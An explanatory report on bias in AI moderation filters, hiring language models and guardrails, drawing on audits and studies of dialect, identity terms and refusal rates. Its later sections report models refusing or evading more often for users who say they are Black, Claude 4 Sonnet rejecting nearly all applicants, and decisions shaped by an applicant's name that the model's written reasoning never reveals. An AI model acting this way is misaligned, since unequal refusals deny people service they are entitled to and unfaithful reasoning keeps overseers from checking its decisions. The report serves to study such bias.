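New examples cannot help if the input lacks the information needed to classify it. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but is often playful in African American communities. Suppose 30 in 100 uses of the sentence are insults. A classifier that receives only those three words can do no better than give every use a score of 0.3, and a million more examples would only make its estimate of that figure more precise. Developers would have to add the rest of the conversation to the input, in both the training examples and new cases.

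When the input contains the information needed to label it correctly, augmentation can teach the classifier to distinguish cases that no layer using only its outputs could tell apart. Suppose the film festival notice and a homophobic insult both score 0.82, so any threshold treats them alike. After training on harmless sentences about gay people's festivals, weddings and careers, the classifier might score the notice at 0.1 and the insult still at 0.82, and a threshold could then separate them.

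## Moderation filters that have biases of their own

A moderation filter is itself a trained classifier, so it can have the same faults as the model it checks. For example, platforms use models like the toxicity classifier in the previous section as filters.

### How a filter works

A filter can check what a user writes, what a language model answers, or both together. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, describe how platforms use the filters that large technology companies offer as online services:

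1. The platform sends a text to the service.
2. The filter returns a score for each category of harm, such as hate, violence or sexual content.
3. The platform compares the scores with thresholds that it has usually chosen itself.
4. If a score is too high, the platform deletes the text, restricts who can see it, adds a warning or passes it to a human moderator.

Many newer filters are language models that apply a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, receives a text and a policy on hate speech and is asked whether the text breaks the policy. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes". *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to such models because Perspective, a widely used filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw, is shutting down. A platform can change a written policy without retraining anything, but the model still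 interprets the policy using what it learned in training.

Filters also tend to receive less context than a human reader has. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message telling a 13-year-old not to mention some chats to their mother. The message is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. A filter that receives only the words must score it the same in both cases.

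### How annotators' judgements became part of the filters

The best-known evidence on dialect dates from 2019, when Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators' toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets were correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on those datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in the dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American.

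Those figures are not error rates for a current filter, but the mechanism still matters because new filters are also trained on human labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A filter trained on such labels would block harmless posts by Black users and let through abuse aimed at them.

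Words that name a group cause a similar problem, as "gay" did in the previous section. Hartmann and colleagues found that annotators of HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences containing certain neutral terms for minorities.

### Audits of commercial services

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four moderation services: OpenAI's moderation filter, Perspective, Google Cloud's filter and Clarifai. They sent each service online comments that mentioned a single identity, and compared how often it flagged comments about different groups at a threshold of 0.5. All four had larger gaps between groups for sexual orientation than for the other characteristics. OpenAI's gaps were the largest overall, and Google's were close to those of a classifier that flags at random.

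Google's result is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because its filter flagged a larger share of comments than the others did, and a filter that flags nearly everything will treat all groups alike. Some of its 16 categories, such as health and finance, also have little to do with harm. The measure includes correct flags, so part of a gap between groups could come from real differences in how much abuse the comments contained. Raising the threshold to 0.7 narrowed some gaps and widened others.

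Hartmann and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to five services, using test sets in which half the texts were hateful. The table gives results for two of these sets. One contains online comments with explicit abuse, and the other consists mainly of machine-written statements that demean a group without slurs.

| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Implicit: hate missed |
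|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure is doubtful because the accuracy published beside it implies that the filter missed about 54%. Perspective had an advantage on the explicit comments, which come from a dataset published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

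Some of these errors come from badly chosen thresholds. For a hateful and a harmless text picked at random from the implicit set, Perspective gives the hateful one the higher score about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore catch much more hate with a moderate increase in wrongful flags. No threshold would make Google's filter work on texts about disabled people, because it scored the hateful text higher only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Google's filter also flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

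Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity terms by swapping them in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing the majority term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly, and the services were also more likely to miss hate against Latino and Asian people. Because the filters rely on identity terms, they score text too high when it contains certain terms and miss hate that doesn't use the familiar ones.

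### Stories that filters suppress

Filters also check text that AI systems write, including fiction. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five filters on about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. For each of nine groups, they divided the false positive rate on texts about the group by the filter's overall false positive rate. The table shows the worst-affected group for each of the three filters that give yes-or-no verdicts.

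| Filter | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt (Anthropic) | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

OpenAI's filter had the largest ratio, 5.05, but Claude blocked more of the acceptable texts about men. OpenAI's overall false positive rate on the longer texts was only about 3%, so its ratio means that it blocked about 15% of the acceptable texts about men, while Claude blocked about 25%.

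Proebsting and colleagues treated a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers, but many of the blocked summaries described shootings or other violence. A filter with a strict policy on violence might block them correctly by its own standard. If stories about men contain more violence, that could explain much of the ratio for men.

The reasons for blocking also differed between groups, which a single toxicity score would not have shown. The filters tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hate, and texts about gay or straight people as sexual.

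There was some evidence that suppliers can reduce the problem. Perspective's worst ratio was 1.58, for texts about LGBT people, although this compares typical scores rather than false positive rates. OpenAI had trained its filter partly on template sentences filled in with different identity terms, similar to those in the previous section. On a test set of such sentences, the ratio was almost zero for seven of the nine groups but still 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people.

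The choice of supplier also affects which speech a platform blocks. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that they often differed in what they classified as hate speech. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the classifications differed less for statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than for statements about education or class.

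### Reclaimed slurs and languages other than English

Most of the filter versions in these audits are now out of date, but newer tests find related problems. Chance and Chang tested filters on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted community use with pride or affection. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. The filters agreed little with the annotators overall, and mostly no better than chance on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

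One filter, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so this test was outside its main purpose. But a platform that used it for social media posts would get the same result.

Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The added sentence worked largely like a higher threshold, so the model flagged fewer harmless posts but probably missed more abuse.

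Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available filters in eleven languages. All three authors have ties to a company that sells a competing kind of detection system, which gives them an interest in finding fault with existing ones, but they published their code and the result for every test case. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or profanity. These are the results for two recent filters in four of the languages:

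| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless cases flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless cases flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Native speakers could tell the hateful Arabic cases from the harmless ones well, so the task was possible.

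The 8B version of Qwen3Guard was far better than a much smaller version at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi. The average improved, but the gap between the best and worst language grew. Both versions, like WildGuard, are mainly meant for requests to language models, so they may perform better in normal use than they did here.

### Image filters and English dialects

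Image generators often use a filter to screen the user's written request. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether such filters respond differently when the same request is made in another dialect. They had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of five dialects. The filters tested included NSFW-T and LatentGuard, which are openly available, and OpenAI's commercial service.

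| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged 28 percentage points more harmless prompts in Chicano English than in standard English. OpenAI's filter made the opposite error, catching slightly less of the harmful content in dialect, and had hardly any false positives in any version. LatentGuard worked better in Chicano English than in standard English, catching 8 points more harmful prompts and flagging 1 point fewer harmless ones. Kim, Choi and Kim describe LatentGuard's higher rates as oversensitivity, but catching more harmful prompts is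 not a fault in itself.

These differences might have come from unfamiliar spelling in general. To check, the researchers added random typing errors to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance using a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content. They repeated this five times with different errors.

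Typing errors clearly did not explain the effect of dialect on NSFW-T. Errors matched to Chicano English changed the share of harmless prompts it flagged by only 0.1 points. One prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English. The control was less decisive for OpenAI's filter, where typing errors matched to Jamaican English lowered the share of harmful prompts caught by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for the dialect itself.

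The study's main weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. In the skateboard example, GPT-5.4 turned "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff", which reads more like a caricature than a translation. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the harmless prompts in Chicano English scored 0.61 against their originals, only slightly higher than the 0.56 for two different standard prompts on the same kind of subject. Translating the prompts back into standard English suggested that they kept their meaning, but the 28-point gap may not apply to what real speakers write.

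Kim, Choi and Kim then retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the amount of training data constant, varied the share of it in standard English and averaged the results of ten runs. The gap below is the average difference in false positive rate between a dialect and standard English.

| Training data | Average gap | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
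| Only standard English | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard English | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99.5% standard English, with dialects drawn more often | 3.0 points | 90.8% |
| 99% standard English | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

Very little dialect data was enough to close the gap. When it made up only half a percent of the data, however, a gap remained. Sampling it more often during training helped, but the gap still averaged 3 points and results varied widely between runs. A more complex method that also focused on the worst-served group did little better.

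The near-perfect scores suggest the test was easy. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the filter may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. The test prompts also came from the same machine translation as the training prompts.

Retraining one filter also leaves other safeguards unchanged. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to each request before the generator draws the picture. It moved the picture noticeably away from the request for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40–50% of those in the dialects. Another method, which steers the picture while the generator draws it, caused such changes in at most 1% of cases in every dialect. Without safeguards, the generator produced about equally harmful pictures in all six varieties, so the bias came mainly from how the safeguards processed the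 text.

### When a biased model meets a biased filter

Suppose a forum uses a classifier to remove abusive posts and then adds a filter that can remove more. Group A writes in standard English and group B in a dialect. Each group has written 1,000 harmless posts and 200 abusive ones. The table uses invented figures to compare two possible filters.

| | A: harmless posts removed | B: harmless posts removed | A: abusive posts removed | B: abusive posts removed |
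|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| With a filter that mistakes dialect for abuse | 88 | 208 | 160 | 168 |
| With a filter that recognises little in the dialect | 145 | 145 | 160 | 140 |

The filter that misclassifies dialect as abuse removes 4% of the harmless posts that the classifier left up in group A and 12% of those in group B. Because the classifier is also biased against group B, the filter widens the gap in false positive rates from 5 to 12 percentage points.

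The other filter removes 10% of the remaining harmless posts in group A and only 5% in group B. The two biases offset each other, and both groups end up with a false positive rate of 14.5%, so the system would look fair in an audit that compared only false positive rates. But the filter has removed another 95 harmless posts from group A and another 45 from group B. It also misses more of the abuse written in dialect, much of which may be aimed at group B's own members.

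Some filters have this second kind of bias. NSFW-T flagged about half as many harmless prompts in Jamaican English as in standard English. Both filters in the language table flagged the fewest harmless cases in Hindi, where they also missed the most hate.

The total also depends on whether the classifier and the filter make the same mistakes. Suppose the filter on its own would wrongly remove 150 of group B's harmless posts. If its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier has already removed about 15 of those posts, and the two together remove 235. If both react to the same dialect words, the classifier might already have removed 90 of the 150, and the total is only 160. Shared mistakes reduce the total here because either system can remove a post on its own. In the earlier benefits example, both systems had to flag a person, so shared mistakes caused the disparity.

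### What filters can still do well

Biased filters can still prevent a lot of harm. Amazon's filter caught about 92% of the explicit abuse in Hartmann and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments. Without filters, platforms would have to leave more abuse online or have more people read it, work that is often poorly paid and harmful to their mental health. Too little moderation can also hurt the groups that filters are biased against. Sabadin and colleagues point to Myanmar, where an assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

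A platform can also change a filter's threshold or written policy much faster than it can retrain a language model, and it can set a different threshold for each language. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless case a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold for both makes little sense. A platform can usually detect the language from the text without asking users for sensitive information. Dialects are harder to detect, and setting a threshold for a dialect may come close to setting one for an ethnic group.

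Separate thresholds would not solve the whole problem, because the same classifier ranked hateful cases above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance in every language.

Translating a policy can also change a filter's verdicts. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an experiment published by Mozilla.ai, used filters to judge chatbot answers to questions from asylum seekers. One filter, Glider, judged the same answers under an English policy and its Farsi translation. Its two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36–53% of cases, depending on which chatbot had written the answers. Another filter, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score this much, but it was also more lenient than the human judge. The experiment used only 30 questions in each language and ran these two filters once, so some of the differences may be random.

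To tune a filter, a platform needs enough test cases in each language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language with an error rate 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. Each kind of error needs its own set of cases. With only 100 cases in each of ten languages, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points between the highest and lowest error rates.

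Buyers cannot rely on suppliers for these figures. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the five services published very little about fairness tests. Perspective was the most open about its training data and performance, but it is now closing. For several current filters, the available results by group come from outside researchers. Sabadin and colleagues cover Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard by language; Kim, Choi and Kim cover OpenAI's filter by dialect; and Chance and Chang cover OpenAI's filter, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard for three reclaimed slurs. Suppliers that publish results should give both false positive and false negative rates for every language. Judged by false positives alone, Qwen3Guard would appear to treat Hindi speakers best, although it misses 77% of the hate in Hindi.

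## Refusals and instructions inside language models

Moderation filters sit outside the model they check, but developers also build guardrails into language models. These built-in guardrails matter more as organisations use the models to judge people. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in four organisations uses automation or AI in hiring, and says many hiring managers use language models to grade résumés.

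An employer can turn a general-purpose language model into a classifier with a prompt that describes the job, includes a résumé and asks whether to interview the applicant, yes or no. The probability the model assigns to "Yes" serves as the score, as with the filter ShieldGemma. Each hiring model in the Stanford study served one position, but a language model can judge applicants for any job.

These models usually have three kinds of guardrail:

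- Training to refuse. People rate the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. If raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the model learns to refuse similar requests.
- Training to avoid offensive statements. The same human feedback makes demeaning remarks about a group less likely.
- Written instructions. The employer adds a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to ignore race, sex and similar characteristics.

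The first two change the model, so they are not strictly layers, although a buyer receives them ready-made. The third is a layer, and probably the cheapest. All three may change what the model writes about a group without changing how it scores the group's members. For example, a model that never calls anyone lazy can still give some applicants lower scores than equally qualified ones.

### Judging people by their dialect

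Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether a model's statements about a group match its judgements of the group's members. They used this procedure:

1. Take 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation starts "I am so happy when I wake up".
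2. Put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".
4. Compare the two probabilities for each pair of texts, and average the results over all pairs.

For an adjective *x*, the association with the dialect is the average of

log [ *P*(*x* after the African American English text) / *P*(*x* after the standard English text) ].

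If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first text and 1% after the second, the result for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. The prompts never mention race and the paired texts have the same meaning, so the difference must come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about Black people directly. Two of the 12 model versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been trained with human feedback. These two models' strongest associations with Black people were all positive, such as "brilliant", while their strongest associations with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy".

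To see what training with human feedback had contributed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of race | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second row is not. The contrast is large, though it comes from only one pair of models. The researchers suggest that it arises because developers remove the racism they know about. Common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

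The associations also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs.

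The percentages from the conviction test are a poor guide to what a current model would do with a real case file, because no court would convict someone over an unrelated tweet and six of the eight model versions tested had no human feedback training. But the gap in convictions appeared in every model family tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain the gap, because texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern.

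### Comparing people side by side

Newer models show the same bias, and the format of the question affects its size. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first on its own and then next to its translation.

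The researchers divided the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. On this measure, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When rating tweets separately, all three models rated standard English as more articulate, with effects of about 0.6 to 0.7. The effect for determination was below 0.2. When the models rated the tweets side by side, DeepSeek's effects grew by 52% on average, and most of the other two models' gaps also grew.

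This matters to an employer who asks a model to pick the best of several applicants. The test probably exaggerates the problem, though, because the two tweets differed only in dialect, while real applicants differ in many other ways that a model can compare. The study also measured ratings of traits, not hiring decisions. Even so, an employer could easily avoid the extra bias from direct comparison by having the model score applicants one at a time and then sorting the scores.

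Telling the models which tweet was in which dialect widened the side-by-side gap for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models responded favourably when a prompt named race. But Hofmann and colleagues named the race without showing the dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the dialect and labelled it. A model could easily produce flattering adjectives for "Black" and still give a labelled dialect text a low rating.

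Kondapally and colleagues then tried to repair Llama with further training. They trained it to give the African American English version of each tweet the same rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialects narrowed for about half of the traits, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of which ones. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, including intelligence, though most changes were small. The training had used separate ratings, so an employer who wants a model to rank applicants would need to train and test it on rankings.

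### When training changes the decision

Guardrails can change a model's decisions as well as its words. When a résumé reveals the applicant's group through a name or an explicit statement, training appears to change the decision, sometimes by too much.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications, using more than 24,000 job postings for each model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, selected applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names. Later models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names instead. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examined 29 models and 177 occupations. Overall, the models favoured women and Black applicants and penalised disabled applicants. Alignment, which includes training with human feedback, increased the advantage for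 women and reduced the penalty for disability without removing it.

An advantage for Black-sounding names does not compensate for a bias against African American English, because the people who benefit are not the ones who are harmed. In a hypothetical example, a model selects 30% of white applicants for interview. Among equally qualified Black applicants, it selects 35% of those who write in standard English and 25% of those whose cover letters contain features of African American English. If these two groups are the same size, the model selects 30% of Black applicants overall, so an audit that compares only racial groups would find no disparity. A tester would have to vary the name and the dialect separately to find the problem.

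### Telling a model not to discriminate

Written instructions worked well in early tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Claude 2.0 short descriptions of people and asked it to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. They changed the person's race, sex and age and measured how this affected the log odds of a "yes". They then added instructions, for example that discrimination is illegal or that the model must ignore demographic information.

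In these tests, the instructions changed the model's decisions as well as its wording. The best instructions cut the discrimination score to about 0.15, where zero would mean equal treatment and 0.15 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of a "yes". The new decisions still had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

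Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this success was fragile. They changed the names on real résumés to signal race and sex, then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over all four.

With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between Black and white applicants and between men and women were close to zero. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The racial gaps all favoured Black applicants,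 and smaller gender gaps favoured women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

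Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the applicant's name, and with it their apparent race or sex, was different. Neither characteristic appeared in the model's written reasoning, so an employer checking it for signs of discrimination would have found none.

Later studies also give reasons to doubt that instructions work. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favoured women when assessing Japanese résumés, even when explicitly instructed to be fair. The bias came mainly from applicants' names, which suggests that hiding names would reduce it. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés from Singapore and found that the models could still infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke and gender from hobbies. Résumés with signs of a Chinese or white man did better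 than those with signs of a Malay or Indian woman. Asking the models to justify their choices did not reliably reduce the disparity and sometimes increased it.

Instructions about dialect have mixed results too. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences and asked eight questions about each writer, such as which job would suit them. Another language model scored the answers for bias on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the score was for African American English than for standard English.

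| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Instruction to check for bias step by step | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Separate critique and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Without an instruction to ignore dialect, Claude chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of the 15 writers in African American English and 8 of the 15 in standard English. With the instruction, it chose "software engineer" for six writers in the first group instead of one. For Llama, the same instruction slightly widened the overall gap.

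The last method uses one step to answer the question, a second to flag unsupported conclusions and a third to rewrite the answer. It did best for all three models, but the test used only 15 pairs, and the judge, itself a language model, may share the bias. The judge also scored written answers, so some of the improvement may come from more careful wording. Ullasci and colleagues do report that Llama's choices about jobs and trust became more even. Critique and revision is worth testing on more pairs, preferably by counting decisions.

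### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the numbers that a model computes as it reads a résumé. At each stage of processing, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts, including race and sex. The edit works as follows:

1. Give the model two sets of texts that differ in the race of the person described, and average the activations for each set.
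2. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to get a direction *u* that separates the two groups.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along this direction, and call the midpoint *b*.
4. For each new text, move the activations **v** to the midpoint along *u* and leave everything else unchanged:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·*u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the average is 3 for Black applicants and 1 for white applicants, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves a résumé at 2.8 and another at 1.1 both to 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them in its decision. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex and applied both edits throughout the model.

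In the realistic hiring tests, this edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés contained no names but mentioned a link with a historically Black or mostly white college. The researchers found the directions using simple artificial texts, so the edit carried over to a different kind of document and a different signal of race.

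The edit acts on the model's inference about race, whereas deleting a name removes only one source of that inference. But the edit removes only information along the chosen directions, and a model may also represent race or sex in other ways. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women. They did not test dialect, which may need its own direction.

The edit had only small side effects on most models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

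The edit counts as a layer because nobody retrains the model, but it needs access to the model's internal activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the openly available models. An employer who uses GPT-4o through an online service would have to rely on the supplier to make the edit. The tests showed that the edited models treat matching applicants alike, but could not measure whether they choose the right people, because the résumés had no known outcomes.

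### Unequal refusals

When a model refuses, it gives no decision, which can be the best response to a bad question. In the study by Ullasci and colleagues, Claude began refusing to choose adjectives for some writers when told to check for bias, which is reasonable when the only evidence is one sentence. In hiring, though, somebody still has to assess the applicant. The Japanese study left GPT-4o out of a comparison of results with and without a privacy filter because it refused 42% of the time.

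Refusals can also be unequal. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive that denies the person a service, and answering a harmful one is a miss.

Early evidence concerned GPT-3.5. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, started conversations with a short biography of an imaginary user, followed by a sensitive request. Some requests asked for an argument in favour of a political position. These are the shares that the model refused:

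| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning argument | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning argument | 68% | 40% |

The model mostly withheld arguments that the user would probably disagree with. When users asked for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, it refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some imaginary users and answered for others, so the refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. ChatGPT also wrote the imaginary users' biographies, with only five for each group.

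In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so the results come from Gemma-3-12B.

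Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse one who claimed to be Singaporean. These prompts differed by only one word, so the stated identity must have caused the gaps. With instructions in African American English, the estimated difference from the white baseline was only 0.6 points.

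Almost none of these refusals cited a policy. Of 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, 38 were outright refusals and 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. The published counts give these approximate rates of evasion:

| User | Evasions | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| States that he is white or Singaporean | 848 | 19% |
| Writes in African American English | 116 | 5% |
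| Writes in standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Writes in Singaporean English | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías stress that users did better when they sounded like members of a group than when they named it. Most of that difference comes from giving a biography at all, since white and Singaporean users who gave one also met far more evasions than users who gave none. The gap between the Black user and the other two who gave biographies is clearer evidence of unequal treatment. A count of outright refusals would not have shown this gap, because the white user received the most, 15.

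Refusals can also depend on whom a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last with its safety filters on and off. Khorramrouz and Levy turned requests for demeaning text from the WildGuardMix dataset into 800 templates, then filled in each template once for each of 41 groups, which gave 32,800 prompts.

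All the requests were harmful, so the models should have refused every one. But they refused requests about Mexicans more often than requests about Americans, Canadians or French people. Among religious groups, they refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Every model except GPT-4o also refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women. For GPT-4o, the differences between genders were not statistically significant. When a request combined two groups, as with Mexican men, the models refused about as often as they did for the more protected of the two groups alone.

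Khorramrouz and Levy describe this as a bias in the guardrails, since the models comply more often with requests for demeaning text about some groups than about others. The results do not show whether the models detect harm to Mexicans better or refuse more often whenever a prompt mentions them. If they refuse more often at any mention, they would also refuse more harmless requests about Mexicans, the same fault that identity terms cause in moderation filters. A tester could find out by filling in harmless templates with the same 41 groups and comparing how often the models refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones for each group.

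## Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers

When a language model refuses to judge an applicant, somebody else has to decide. Many organisations plan such a handover, and human review is the safeguard they cite most often. There are two common designs:

- **Abstention.** The model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Researchers also call this deferral or selective classification.
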